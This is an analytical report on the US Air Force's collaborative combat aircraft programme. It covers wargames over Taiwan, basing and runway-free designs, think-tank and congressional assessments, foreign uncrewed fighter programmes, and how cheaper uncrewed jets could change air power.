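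The teams put their CCAs as close to Taiwan as they could, in southern Japan and the northern Philippines. They accepted the greater danger because the aircraft were cheaper than crewed fighters and, they assumed, needed less support. Being close let the aircraft reach farther into defended airspace and stay there longer.

Missiles ran short before fuel did, as the original plans could have used up the Air Force's entire regional stock of air-to-air missiles in less than a week. The teams therefore replaced some missile carriers with CCAs that jam radars or act as decoys. They also judged C-130 flights to the forward islands too risky to rely on, so they stocked replacement aircraft there in advance and suggested uncrewed cargo planes for later deliveries. They depended heavily on local suppliers for fuel, food and water, which would require agreements with Japan and the Philippines before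 a war.

The participants concluded that large CCA operations were feasible if the Air Force kept the aircraft's supply needs low. Their expert judgement is useful, but the exercise assumed that CCAs would need far less maintenance than crewed jets, which nobody has yet shown in sustained operations. Some participants also worked for companies that hope to sell the aircraft.

### Flying without a runway

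The most complete escape from runway attacks is an aircraft that takes off from a road, a launching rail or a small concrete pad. The designs in Gunzinger's exercise suggest what an air force would give up:

| Imaginary design | Take-off | Return | Payload | Range (nautical miles) | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA-3, fighter | 5,000-foot runway | Runway | 3,000 lb, six AMRAAMs | 2,000 | $30–40 million |
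| CCA-6, fighter | Ground launcher or another aircraft | Possibly by parachute | 1,500 lb, two AMRAAMs | 1,200 | $2–15 million |
| CCA-10, scout | Road, rail or 2,500-foot runway | Road or runway | 400 lb, no weapons | 2,000 | $2–15 million |
| CCA-5, fighter | Ground launcher or another aircraft | None | 500 lb, two AMRAAMs | 1,000 | $2–6 million |

These are rough planning figures, and some are inconsistent. For example, two AMRAAMs weigh about 700 pounds, more than CCA-5's whole payload. The general pattern is still plausible, because a launcher or parachute limits an aircraft's weight.

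Short range can cancel much of the benefit. CCA-6 could fly at most 600 nautical miles out and still return, so it could not make the round trip to Taiwan from the airfields in southern Japan, which are 800 miles from the island. It would have to launch from Okinawa or the northern Philippines, where more Chinese missiles can reach it, or from under the wing of a larger aircraft that needs a runway. Its launchers would be harder to find than an airfield, but their crews would still need regular deliveries of fuel and missiles.

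Vertical take-off avoids the launching rail but requires more thrust than the aircraft weighs. On a runway, a jet can take off with thrust of about a third of its weight because the wings provide the lift. An engine with 3,000 pounds of thrust can therefore get a loaded aircraft of about 9,000 pounds off a runway, but one taking off vertically must weigh less than 3,000 pounds. Shield AI's planned X-BAT, which is supposed to take off and land vertically, has an engine with nearly ten times that thrust. Such an engine costs more to buy and burns more fuel.

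The crewed F-35B can take off from a short strip and land vertically, but its lift fan takes up space that the F-35A uses for fuel. The F-35B's combat radius is about 450 nautical miles, roughly a quarter less than the F-35A's.

An aircraft launched by rocket needs less engine power, because a booster provides the extra thrust for a few seconds and then falls away. The original Kratos Valkyrie takes off this way and lands by parachute. High winds and a fault in the recovery system damaged it when it landed after its third flight, in 2019. Landing by parachute also delays the next flight, since a crew has to find the aircraft, bring it back, inspect it and fit a new booster. If that took 12 hours instead of the two in Sharp's example, the rate would fall from 2.1 sorties a day to 1.1, and an air force would need nearly twice as many aircraft to fly the same number of sorties.

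One-way aircraft do not need to be recovered, but every launch uses one up. The three teams in the Mitchell exercise together asked for 145 percent of the one-way CCAs that the organisers expected to be available in 2030. Two teams planned to use their entire share in the first few days.

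## How the American programme and its foreign counterparts have been assessed

In June 2026 the US Air Force ordered its first CCAs into production, three years after announcing the fleet it wanted and before it had a complete plan for supplying them in a war. Three months later it set a much larger goal. Australia and Turkey have smaller programmes, but each has hit a flying target with a missile fired from an uncrewed jet, which the US Air Force has not yet publicly done.

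### From a plan for 1,000 aircraft to production

In March 2023 Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, proposed a fleet of about 1,000 collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) and said that the number could double. According to Sharp's study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, the figure of 1,000 assumed at least two CCAs for each of 200 new crewed fighters and 300 F-35s. Officials added that crews in bombers, tankers and radar aircraft, or people at ground stations, might also direct CCAs.

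Early in 2024 five companies had design contracts: Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. In April the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to continue. Kendall told Congress that the Air Force would have more than 100 aircraft on order or delivered by September 2029. General Atomics' prototype flew in August 2025, which by the Air Force's count was less than two years after the programme began. Anduril's flew that October.

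Early in 2026 the prototypes began flying with inert missiles, which they did not release. On 6 April one of General Atomics' three aircraft crashed. The other two were grounded for about six weeks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, or a month, according to DefenseScoop. Colonel Helfrich, the Air Force's fighter buyer, said later that the crash had not affected the decision to order aircraft from both companies.

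The Air Force awarded those contracts on 17 June, four months ahead of schedule. They cover the last stage of development and the first three production lots. Each company will start with a small batch, and Helfrich said further orders would depend partly on how well it delivered "capability at speed and scale". The YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A then lost the Y that marks a prototype. In September the Air Force gave the name Vengeance to the FQ-42A, which General Atomics had called Dark Merlin. Anduril's FQ-44A kept the name Fury.

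The fleet goal has changed several times:

| Announced | Number of CCAs | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | About 1,000, possibly twice as many | None given |
| Spring 2024 | More than 100 on order or delivered | September 2029 |
| June 2026 | More than 150 bought, about 1,000 eventually | End of the decade for the first 150 |
| September 2026 | At least 500 in service | 2032 |

Some of these goals count aircraft bought, and others count aircraft in service. An aircraft on order may be years from its first flight, while one in service needs a trained unit, spare parts and working software. Going from 150 bought to 500 in service therefore takes more than buying another 350 aircraft. General White, who oversees the programme, said in March 2026 that officials might revise the production plan that summer, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. *Vengeance and Fury* (Stassis, 2026) reports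 that Troy Meink, the current Air Force Secretary, announced the result on 14 September. *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Air Force also wants 500 other new drones to succeed the Reaper.

Testing sped up after the contracts. In July Anduril's Fury fired the programme's first missile, an inert AMRAAM (Stassis, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, 2026). By September it had flown alongside F-35s, and in November General Atomics' aircraft fired its own first missile. Both types are due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that the Air Force says it will release only "limited details" afterwards and won't discuss what it hopes to achieve. Outsiders may therefore find it hard to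 tell whether the exercise went well.

Funding has grown along with the plan. Congress provided $891 million for fiscal 2026 and the Air Force requested $1.431 billion for 2027, according to Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031*. The 2027 figure appears to cover only development, because it is close to the $1.37 billion that Air & Space Forces Magazine gives for that purpose. The Air Force also wants $996.5 million to buy aircraft and $150 million for advance purchases, bringing the total request to about $2.6 billion. At the start of December, DefenseScoop still described the procurement money as a request.

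Increment 2 is much less settled. In late 2025 officials thought they could need another year to decide what they wanted (Tirpak, 2025, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Missions Come into Focus*). Up to six of the designs now under study could go forward, and the concept phase could end by May 2027 (Novelly, 2026, *Up to six designs could move ahead*). Foreign governments may also take part, and in April 2026 the Netherlands agreed with the Air Force to acquire prototype CCAs, according to Air Combat Command.

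### CSBA's seven steps

Sharp's 2025 study is the broadest public assessment of the programme. He divides the fielding of a new weapon into seven steps, from defining the problem to learning from experience, and rates the Air Force's progress on each. He used public documents, Air Force briefings and confidential conversations with more than 30 people in the defence industry, as well as the survey, the Taiwan model and the history of the Lightning Bug.

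The ratings below are Sharp's. The last column adds what has happened since.

| Step | Sharp's rating in 2025 | Developments by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Define the problem | Significant progress | New leaders kept the programme and raised its goal |
| Generate resources | Significant to moderate | First large request for money to buy aircraft |
| Develop the capability | Moderate to limited | Two designs in production, mission software still in competition |
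| Prepare organisations | Moderate | Air Force personnel ran a week of flights themselves |
| Deploy | Limited | Plans for units at Beale and Creech, no complete support plan |
| Employ | Moderate to limited | First missile shots and formation flights, no published tactics |
| Adapt | Moderate | Two aircraft makers and six software suppliers under contract |

The Air Force scored best on defining the problem because people outside it already agreed that it had too few aircraft to face China. Both armed services committees and an independent commission on defence strategy had said so or endorsed CCAs. Funding followed, with a first five-year development plan that was larger, after inflation, than the equivalent plans for the new bomber, the new nuclear missile and the next crewed fighter.

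Sharp worried that this support might fade once Kendall left office. The Lightning Bug drone had declined after the Air Force moved it to a command whose former chief reportedly said he would reconsider drones when he was sent "eighteen-inch pilots". So far support has grown under Kendall's successor, Meink, who has promised more aircraft sooner.

Sharp thought the engineering had gone quickly, and the lower rating for development mostly reflects unsettled plans for using the aircraft. A new bomber takes over the old one's missions, units and training schools, but the CCA replaces nothing, so the Air Force has to decide all of these from scratch. Sharp thought it was putting off the choice of missions while officials kept praising the aircraft's usefulness for many tasks. A CCA that waits near Taiwan for hours needs a different design, supply system and reserve from one that fires and leaves.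 Until the Air Force chooses, its planners can't settle how many aircraft, mechanics or spare parts they need.

The organisations that receive the aircraft also have to trust it. One pilot said the technology in early demonstrations was "not much farther along than PowerPoint" as something to take to war. Pilots in later trials found simulated CCAs easier to control than they had expected. Newer companies told Sharp that each project's separate security arrangements sometimes kept them out of experiments, which could deprive the Air Force of good software.

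Deployment received the worst rating. Experts who knew the programme well found its plans for bases and supplies unconvincing. The Air Force's own list of achievements included "actively conducting research" into locations, which Sharp called faint praise. He expected Japan, the Philippines and other hosts to want something in return for the risk of Chinese attack, such as a part in the programme or help making their own uncrewed aircraft work with American ones.

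Sharp criticised the evidence on combat use. The case for an aircraft with no service record has to rest on wargames and simulations, and people inside and outside the Air Force told him that some of this work was not good enough. He wanted the Air Force to publish more of it so that friendly critics could find the mistakes.

Sharp took the optimistic view of his scores, that the early steps are ahead simply because they come first. A pessimist would answer that developing, deploying and employing the aircraft depend on one another, so progress on one means little without the others. In 2026 the Air Force got two designs into production, which is evidence for Sharp's view on development. But it chose those designs before it had worked out how to support them, which gives the pessimistic view some weight.

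Sharp acknowledges that the ratings rest on his judgement and that another researcher could read the same evidence differently. Much of the programme is classified, so its real progress could be better or worse than he found. Many of the people he spoke to worked for companies with money at stake. He tried to allow for this by noting whether each source came from a traditional defence company or a newer one.

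### CSIS's good and bad news

CSIS published its assessment in August 2024, before either prototype had flown. The policy paper draws on budgets, testimony, public events and industry sources, and focuses more on how the Air Force buys CCAs than on how it would use them.

CSIS found four reasons for optimism about CCA. The first was its regular place in the budget, with $8.9 billion planned over five years. Most Pentagon technology projects end as experiments because no service takes responsibility for training, maintenance and bases.

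The second was competition. Lieutenant General Richard Moore, then the Air Force's head of plans, said the service had asked companies questions instead of setting a fixed requirement, and had received ideas it would not have thought of. Losing bidders could also return for later contracts. CSIS compared this with the military's rocket launch contracts, where Blue Origin lost one round, kept investing its own money and won a place in the next.

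CSIS also approved of buying mission software separately from the aircraft, and of choosing Anduril. A venture capitalist had warned in 2021 that private investors would give the Pentagon at most two more years to start buying from new companies. A large contract for one such company would encourage others to stay.

Intelligence reports said that China's leader had told his forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, but the Air Force did not expect to have many CCAs until the end of the decade. Kendall's price was also far above the original $3 million.

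CSIS accepted that $25 million might be reasonable for a well-equipped aircraft, but objected that the Air Force was seeking savings mainly through lower performance and shorter service lives, when it should also have demanded a more efficient industry. It cited the rocket company United Launch Alliance (ULA), which had a near-monopoly on large government launches and charged two to six times as much as SpaceX, justifying its prices by its perfect safety record. Once SpaceX began to win contracts, ULA's new chief executive promised to halve prices within two years, and the company came close without a failed launch. CSIS saw similar waste in the F-35, whose makers advertise more than 1,900 suppliers in 48 states. Spreading the work so widely may win votes in Congress, but it is unlikely to be the cheapest way to build an aircraft.

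This argument is persuasive about prices that a monopoly has inflated. It is less useful for estimating how far the price of a CCA could fall, because competition among five companies should already have removed some of the waste.

CSIS left open whether the CCA would count as an autonomous weapon under Pentagon policy, and whether the Air Force was changing quickly enough for a kind of war that might favour China. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese hardware and software for self-driving cars were often better than American equivalents, and some of the skills behind them could carry over to aircraft.

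### Congress's researchers and auditors

The Congressional Research Service's November 2025 briefing on CCAs lists questions that members of Congress may want to pursue, but gives no verdict because the service advises both parties. The questions include how many aircraft to buy, how they will work with crewed fighters and the other services, how much autonomy to allow, and whether the Air Force has planned properly for testing and manufacture. The briefing also says that hundreds of large uncrewed aircraft will be difficult to store and transport, and suggests that Congress could ask for a report on storage and support.

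Congressional committees were already asking some of these questions. The House Armed Services Committee wanted a briefing on the CCA's missions and how they would affect cost and schedule. The Senate Armed Services Committee asked how the Air Force would include F-35s, the National Guard and the Reserve in its plans for operating CCAs, and whether the Experimental Operations Unit was duplicating the work of other test organisations. Both the research service and the committees concentrated on areas where Sharp had found the least progress.

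GAO's July 2026 review of 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes has no separate entry for CCA, though it includes another uncrewed aircraft, the Navy's MQ-25 tanker. Auditors chose programmes by cost and stage of development, so the lack of an entry does not imply approval or criticism.

GAO found that major programmes now take an average of more than 12 years to deliver their first usable capability. CCAs will have taken about seven years from Kendall's announcement if they enter service around 2030. GAO also found that 18 of 40 programmes on a faster purchasing route had started with immature technology, which later slowed them. It recommended that fast programmes begin only with proven technology or develop the unproven parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

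The Air Force is buying mission software separately from the aircraft, so software delays need not stop aircraft production. But an airframe without good mission software is of little use in combat, and the Air Force plans to choose its main software supplier only in summer 2027, a year after it ordered the aircraft.

### Where the assessors disagree

CSIS and Sharp disagree most about how much the Air Force should specify. CSIS praised it for leaving requirements open because companies could propose something better, while Sharp thought too much remained open. They can both be right, because companies need freedom before the Air Force chooses a design, and the people who plan bases and missile stocks need firm decisions afterwards. The first increment now has a firm main mission in air combat, which addresses part of Sharp's criticism. Increment 2 still has the problem he described, and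 Meink's promise that CCAs will take on many of the missions of crewed fighters could make the first aircraft's role unclear again too.

Sharp was impressed that the Air Force had narrowed the field to two designs within two years, but CSIS found the schedule slow given a possible war in 2027. The early contracts help, and the order is larger than the one Kendall described, but Trevithick reports that the Air Force still hopes to have its first CCAs in operational service only towards the end of the decade. The contracts therefore ease doubts about whether the Air Force would buy CCAs more than they ease CSIS's concern about the schedule.

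Companies told Sharp that they couldn't make long-term production plans if they had to compete again for each increment. A contract for three lots gives Anduril and General Atomics some certainty, but neither has publicly said how many aircraft it can count on.

CSIS expected losing bidders to keep investing, and Northrop Grumman did. The Air Force designated the company's new design, Talon Blue, the YFQ-48A, and the aircraft had flown by early October 2026, according to Rogoway (2026), in *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown*. But when the Air Force reopened the first increment to all five bidders, the two original winners won again. The open competition still favoured them because they had spent two years developing their aircraft largely with government money, while the others would have had to pay for the same work themselves.

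The contracts did little to settle the argument about cost. In September 2024 industry experts told Sharp that the Air Force was aiming for $10 million or less for the first aircraft. Officials now say only that they are beating a goal of about $30 million. Air Force officials have also said that they don't consider the CCA attritable. Sharp says they see it as something between an attritable aircraft and an advanced fighter. CSIS would like it to be closer to an attritable aircraft.

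### The US Navy and Marine Corps

Programmes outside the US Air Force are easiest to compare by what each aircraft has done, because a model at an air show may never fly, and an aircraft that has flown may never carry a weapon or join a squadron.

| Aircraft | First flight | Weapons shown in use | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQ-42A and FQ-44A, US Air Force | 2025 | AMRAAMs fired at digital targets | Expected towards the end of the decade |
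| MQ-58 Valkyrie, US Marine Corps | 2019 | Released a small drone in 2021 | First aircraft due in 2029 |
| MQ-28 Ghost Bat, Australia | 2021 | AMRAAM destroyed a target drone | Operational version on order |
| Kizilelma, Turkey | 2022 | Missile hit a jet-powered target drone | First deliveries planned for 2026 |
| GJ-11, China | 2013 | No public firing | Possibly in operational use |
| S-70 Okhotnik, Russia | 2019 | No public air-to-air firing | Seen over Ukraine, status unclear |

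The Marine Corps has chosen the Valkyrie, a small Kratos jet that the Air Force found too small for its own programme. The Navy's effort is "still very much in its infancy", according to Trevithick. This is partly because carrier aircraft need stronger landing gear, protection from salt water and a way to move safely around a crowded deck.

The Navy's experimental X-47B, a stealthy uncrewed jet, landed on an aircraft carrier in 2013 and refuelled in flight two years later. It met nearly all of its design goals, but the Navy then decided that it needed a tanker more than an uncrewed attack aircraft. The X-47B never joined a squadron, and the project led to the MQ-25 tanker.

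### Australia and Turkey

Boeing's Australian branch developed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat with the Royal Australian Air Force. Australia first ordered ten for development and testing. It shares classified information with the United States about the aircraft's sensors and datalinks.

In December 2025 an MQ-28 flew over the Woomera test range with two crewed aircraft, an F/A-18F fighter and an E-7A, which carries a large radar and a crew of controllers. The fighter found and tracked a jet-powered target drone and shared the data. An operator in the E-7A authorised the attack, and the MQ-28 destroyed the target with an AMRAAM missile. The Australian government then ordered six aircraft of an improved version intended for operational use.

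In a test in late 2025, the Kizilelma, made by the Turkish company Baykar, tracked a jet-powered target drone with its own radar and hit it with a Turkish Gökdoğan missile from beyond visual range. Crewed F-16s flew alongside.

The Turkish test is better evidence that an uncrewed jet can find its own target, while the Australian test is better evidence that it can fight as part of a team. An aircraft with its own radar costs more, but it loses less of its usefulness if the enemy jams the datalinks.

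These two countries are ahead of the Air Force in public weapons tests, but not clearly ahead in everything else. The American programme has ordered more aircraft, from more than one maker, and has several companies competing to supply the software that flies them, which may matter more than being first to hit a drone.

In July 2026 the U.S. Air Force reported that it had sent F-15EX fighters to Kadena, in Japan, partly to test how they could work with an Australian MQ-28. If pilots can direct an allied aircraft as easily as an American one, a coalition could share CCAs in a war. Sharing them would also give host countries some of the involvement that Sharp expected them to ask for.

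### China and Russia

China has displayed more types of uncrewed combat jet than any other country, but it publishes little about what they can do. The state-owned company that makes the FH-97 presented it in 2021 and showed an updated version, the FH-97A, in 2024. The company says the update has an improved weapons bay and can take off from aircraft carriers. A display doesn't establish that the software works or that the aircraft is in production.

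The evidence for the GJ-11 Sharp Sword, a stealthy flying wing, is stronger. The original prototype flew in 2013. Satellite images from 2025 showed three GJ-11s at an air base in Tibet, and that November the Chinese air force released footage of one flying with a J-20 stealth fighter and a J-16D jamming aircraft. China may therefore be the first country to bring a stealthy uncrewed combat jet into regular use. But the footage does not show who was controlling the GJ-11 or how much it did by itself. Its shape also suits bombing and reconnaissance better than air combat.

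Russia has flown the Okhotnik over Ukraine, but the best-documented flight ended when a Russian fighter shot it down. Russia has good reason to use any aircraft that works in the war, so the rarity of Okhotnik sightings there suggests that it has few of them or doesn't trust them near good air defences. Russia has also shown a smaller aircraft, the Grom, which is meant to accompany crewed fighters.

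### Europe

European governments have mostly tied their uncrewed aircraft to new crewed fighters. France, Germany and Spain planned a joint fighter with "remote carriers", some reusable and some expendable, as part of a system due to enter service in the mid-2040s. Britain, Italy and Japan have a separate fighter project that also includes uncrewed partner aircraft. When Sharp compared these programmes in early 2025, the French, German and Spanish project was due to hold its first flight demonstration of an expendable carrier in 2029.

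Some companies are trying to move faster. Helsing, whose software flew the Gripen in 2025, presented a full-size design for an uncrewed jet, the CA-1 Europa, that September and planned to fly it in 2027. Airbus chose to adapt the American Valkyrie for the German air force and aimed to have it ready by 2029. Buying an existing airframe saves years of development, and Airbus can still install European mission software. The Dutch agreement with the US Air Force saves time in the same way.

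Forecasts have not kept up with these plans. Sharp cites a 2022 estimate by Janes, a defence information company, that the world would buy more than 2,000 such aircraft by 2031 for $2.3 billion, or little more than $1 million each. The US Air Force alone now wants 500 CCAs by 2032, which would cost $15 billion at $30 million each.

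## What cheaper uncrewed fighters would change in air power

The Congressional Budget Office projects that the American fleet of crewed fighters in the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps will shrink from about 3,300 in 2025 to about 3,000 by 2029, then grow to 3,600 in 2040. By then more than 60 percent will be stealthy, up from 27 percent in 2025, but stealthy jets have been harder to keep ready than older types. The office therefore expects Air Force fighters to be available only 45 percent of the time in 2040, and Navy and Marine Corps fighters 35 percent, so about 1,500 of the 3,600 could fly on an average day.

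### What CCAs would add to the planned fleet

The projection covers only crewed types, so CCAs would be additional to it. The first 150 would add 5 percent to the 2029 fleet. The 500 planned for 2032 would add about a sixth, and 1,000 would add 28 percent to the 2040 fleet.

Availability could change these proportions a lot. If CCAs were no easier to keep ready than the Air Force's crewed fighters, 1,000 of them would provide 450 usable aircraft on an average day in 2040. If 80 percent were ready, they would provide 800, more than half the number of usable crewed fighters. A simple jet that mostly sits in storage might reach 80 percent, but no CCA unit has yet shown that it can.

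The addition looks larger when counted in missiles. If each CCA carries two missiles and each F-35 carries four internally, 150 CCAs carry 300, as many as 75 F-35s. A thousand CCAs, if all were ready, would carry 2,000, nearly as many as all the F-35As likely to be available on an average day in 2040. *Flipping the Script*, a Hudson Institute study (Walton and Patt, 2026), describes an upgrade that would raise the F-35A's internal load to six. With that upgrade, the thousand CCAs would carry about two-thirds as many missiles as the available F-35As.

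Even a small fleet could matter if it were based near a potential conflict. Gunzinger and Penney count only 88 Air Force fighters permanently based in Japan and South Korea. Basing 150 CCAs there would nearly triple the number of combat jets the Air Force keeps within reach of Taiwan, if the host governments agreed and the aircraft had shelters.

### The Mitchell Institute's 2023 wargame

These totals show only how much the aircraft could carry. *The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare* (Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman, 2024) describes a July 2023 exercise in which the Mitchell Institute asked three teams of Air Force and industry experts how they would use CCAs against a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2030. The teams could choose from ten hypothetical CCA types, as well as existing fighters and Reapers. The cheapest CCAs cost $2 million to $15 million, and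 the most expensive, which were supersonic, cost more than $40 million.

One team had to clear the way for an air strike by suppressing Chinese fighters and the KJ-500, a radar aircraft that guides China's long-range missiles. It opened with 110 expendable CCAs, each about the size of a cruise missile and armed with two air-to-air missiles. Bombers and F-15EX fighters would launch about half from a safe distance, and ground crews would launch the rest by rocket from scattered sites in Japan, Palau and the Philippines. Some would listen for enemy aircraft, while others would fly in groups of four to look like crewed fighters. The team wanted Chinese crews to reveal their positions and waste missiles on cheap targets.

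The crewed fighters followed, with eight recoverable CCAs accompanying four F-22s and 16 accompanying eight F-35s. Each of these CCAs carried six missiles, as many as an F-22, and patrolled ahead of the pilots. Another team, which had to protect American tankers and radar aircraft, also sent CCAs first. It timed its second wave to arrive when the Chinese fighters that had reacted to the first were running out of fuel. The third team used uncrewed jammers to provoke Chinese warships into switching on their radars, then attacked the ships with F-35s and CCAs carrying anti-ship missiles.

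For the first two days, the teams requested 562 CCAs, of which 402 were the expendable missile carrier. Using all 402 would cost between $800 million and $6 billion. For the next two weeks, they requested 432 CCAs and shifted towards recoverable types with larger payloads. Nobody chose the supersonic types, because the players thought that at those prices the Air Force should buy more F-35As instead.

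These choices only partly match the Air Force's programme. For the opening days, the players preferred a cheap aircraft that needed no runway. The first real CCAs need runways, and the Air Force has said only that they cost less than about $30 million each. That makes them closer to the types the players wanted later. The teams also requested more CCAs for two days than the Air Force plans to have in service in 2032.

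The players agreed unanimously that CCAs would not reduce the number of advanced crewed fighters the Air Force needs, but the game didn't test this. Each team had a different mission, so there was no comparison between a mixed force and an all-crewed or all-uncrewed one. The organisers also set the price, range and weapons of every CCA. The most popular choice, a $15 million missile carrier, would not be available if nobody could build a useful one at that price. A wargame can show which plans experts find promising and where they expect trouble, but not that the aircraft would work or that the plans would beat China.

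The institute also has an interest in the answer because it belongs to the Air & Space Forces Association, which lobbies for the Air Force. Gunzinger and Stutzriem are retired Air Force officers, and Sweetman worked for Northrop Grumman before founding a consulting firm. In their report, they ask Congress to raise the Air Force's budget by 3 to 5 percent a year for a decade or more. The institute says it is independent and does not promote particular products. The group included many industry experts but still turned down the most expensive aircraft on the list, which is slightly reassuring.

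### Winning control of the air

The institute argued in 2026 that the United States must win air superiority over China, and that CCAs should help a larger crewed fleet do it. Gunzinger and Penney argue that the war in Ukraine has become a long war of attrition because neither side has won control of the air. A similar stalemate over Taiwan would favour China, which is much closer and can fly more sorties. To avoid it, American aircraft would have to destroy missile units, airfields and command centres on the Chinese mainland, some of them more than 1,000 nautical miles inland. Only the F-47 and the new B-21 stealth bomber could do this in large enough numbers.

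The evidence is a second wargame, held in June 2025 and set in 2035. Two teams had roughly the same number of fighters, but one had 40 combat-ready F-47s and about three times as many B-21s as the other. The better-equipped team stopped the invasion "by the thinnest of margins", and the other failed. Both teams had to attack in bursts because they had too few aircraft to keep up the pressure. They used CCAs to harass Chinese forces between the bursts and to absorb missiles meant for crewed jets. Many players doubted the software would be reliable, so they preferred to give CCAs simple tasks that the main attack didn't depend on.

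Gunzinger and Penney warn against treating CCAs as cheap fighters. They expect that giving the early versions a fighter's abilities would delay them and raise their price. This is the most cautious version of the weak claim, that CCAs help the crewed fleet without reducing the number of crewed aircraft bought.

The war in Ukraine shows that fighting without air superiority brings heavy losses, but both sides tried to gain it and failed, so the war doesn't show that it is attainable. The 2025 game also gives reason for doubt, because even the stronger team barely won and lacked the aircraft for a long war. The game's 40 combat-ready F-47s may also be too many for 2035, since the Congressional Budget Office expects only 36 to have arrived by the end of that year. It expects a fleet of about 200 in 2040, well short of the 300 that Gunzinger and Penney want. Attacks deep inside a nuclear power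 are also extremely dangerous, and a president might forbid them.

### Redesigning the force around its bases

Walton and Patt start from a different weakness. They argue that adding aircraft achieves little if China can destroy them on the ground, and they tested the idea in a simulation of a Chinese invasion in 2035. To succeed, China had to land roughly 74,000 soldiers, which took 322 shiploads. The American side fought with four different air forces, all from the same 40 airfields:

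| Air force in 2035 | Change from the current plan | Chinese landings, as a share of what China needed | American aircraft lost | Airfields fighters could use after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current plan | None | 118 percent | 14 percent | 45 percent |
| More aircraft | 482 more aircraft, more weapons and spare parts, for about $100 billion | 106 percent | 16 percent | 35 percent |
| Balanced | Shelters, missile defences, mobile ground units, weapons and spare parts, for $75–100 billion | 43 percent | 6 percent | 95 percent |
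| Balanced, without extra money | About 200 fewer aircraft, some of the same protection and ground units | 64 percent | 13 percent | 75 percent |

Under the current plan, which already included 150 CCAs, China destroyed about 320 aircraft on the ground. The larger air force had 150 more CCAs and lost 446 aircraft on the ground, because parking more aircraft on the same airfields drew more missiles. The extra aircraft also needed more refuelling than the tankers could provide. The balanced force lost only 105 aircraft on the ground.

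Mobile units did much of the balanced force's early fighting. They moved around near the front with anti-ship missiles, very long-range anti-aircraft missiles and small uncrewed aircraft that need no runway. Bombers attacked from well-defended bases farther back. In *Airpower for the Post-Dominance World*, an earlier Hudson paper, Clark and Patt explain why they want specialised units for this job. They calculate that American air forces were deployed to combat at peak intensity for only about 5 percent of the time between 1943 and 2010. If the whole Air Force prepared for a war over Taiwan, it would be badly suited to everything else. A small specialised force could handle the worst case while ordinary fighters and transports remained available for other missions.

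Walton and Patt put more fighters, crewed or uncrewed, last on their list of spending priorities. Their ranking seriously challenges the claim that the side with more aircraft wins, but it doesn't show that CCAs are a bad purchase. The larger air force in the simulation added CCAs along with 300 crewed fighters and 32 bombers, so the simulation can't isolate the effect of the CCAs. CCAs should also need less tanker support than the other fighters did.

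The paper recommends that analysts check whether China could blunt the mobile units, because those units had a large effect. The plan also needs host governments to accept missile launchers on their territory, and the extra missile defences may have to come from an Army with other priorities. The simulation covers only one week, and its verdicts are more definite than its estimates justify. The larger air force missed the threshold by 19 shiploads out of 322, so it would have succeeded under a slightly higher threshold, though it would still have lost 446 aircraft on the ground. Patt advises an investment firm's automation and technology practice and a national security technology company, so he may have an interest in new kinds of equipment.

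### Denying control before seeking it

In *The Future of Airpower Is Denial*, Grieco and Bremer (2025) propose the more modest aim of first stopping the enemy from controlling the air. They argue that modern missiles make this easier than gaining control oneself. An invasion fleet needs safe skies, so the United States could defeat a Chinese invasion by keeping the skies dangerous, without winning the air battle first. It would fight with mobile anti-aircraft missiles, guns, jammers and swarms of cheap drones, supported by some crewed aircraft. Once China had used up much of its strength, American fighters and bombers would try to gain control for short periods and eventually for good.

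They see three advantages. China's leaders would find it harder to believe in a quick victory. The United States could hold China off without bombing the mainland, where China mixes its conventional and nuclear command systems. And China would have to use expensive missiles against cheap targets.

This argument gives the CCA little support. Grieco and Bremer put its price at about $36 million and list it with the F-47 as an aircraft too expensive to buy in large numbers. By their standard, a cheap uncrewed system is a small drone or a truck-mounted missile. A CCA would fit their argument better if it cost $10 million and could take off without a runway, like the expendable type that was popular in the Mitchell game.

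Gunzinger and Penney reply that mutual denial would leave China free to launch missiles, repair its bases and bring in troops from the interior. This objection is strong because China can bombard airfields and ports with ballistic missiles whether or not it controls the sky. It is weaker against the second half of Grieco and Bremer's plan, which aims for eventual air superiority. But that half depends on China running short of weapons first, which is far from certain given how much China's factories can produce.

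The two sides disagree most about who benefits from a stalemate. A stalemate saves Taiwan if Chinese ships fail to cross the strait under fire, but it protects the invaders if they land enough troops first. In Walton and Patt's simulation, each American force eventually sank the whole invasion fleet. The current force took about a week, by which time enough soldiers were ashore, while the balanced force sank the landing ships within two days. Denial can therefore work only if the weapons are already in place when the war begins.

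### Middle powers

The weak claim is enough to make CCAs attractive to a middle power, such as Australia or the Netherlands, that has a modern air force but can't afford a large one. An air force with 40 F-35s could buy 80 CCAs, two for each fighter, for $2.4 billion, about the price of 24 more F-35s. The CCAs would carry 160 missiles, against 96 for the extra F-35s at today's load. The country also wouldn't need to find another 30 pilots, which may be harder than finding the money.

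The disadvantage is the fixed cost of software. If software costs $500 million a year, as in the earlier illustration, a country with 80 aircraft and its own program would spend over $6 million a year per aircraft on software. Middle powers will therefore have to share software with each other or buy it from a larger ally.

A country without modern crewed fighters needs CCAs that can fight on their own, because it has no F-35s to find targets for them. The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019, and Turkey's uncrewed Kizilelma has its own radar. If the Kizilelma can eventually fight without the crewed F-16s that accompanied it in its missile test, other countries that can't buy stealthy crewed fighters could skip them.

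Mobile missiles may be a better purchase than any fighter for a small country that only wants to stop an invasion. Cheap uncrewed systems could therefore make small countries much harder to conquer without giving them much power to fight far from home. Any gain over a neighbour lasts only until the neighbour buys the same systems.

### Allies that buy and allies that build

Buying an American aircraft is quick and gives an ally a share in a large stock of spare parts. It also makes the ally depend on the US government for software updates, which matters more for a CCA than for an older jet. A government that refused to take part in an American war might worry that its next update would be delayed.

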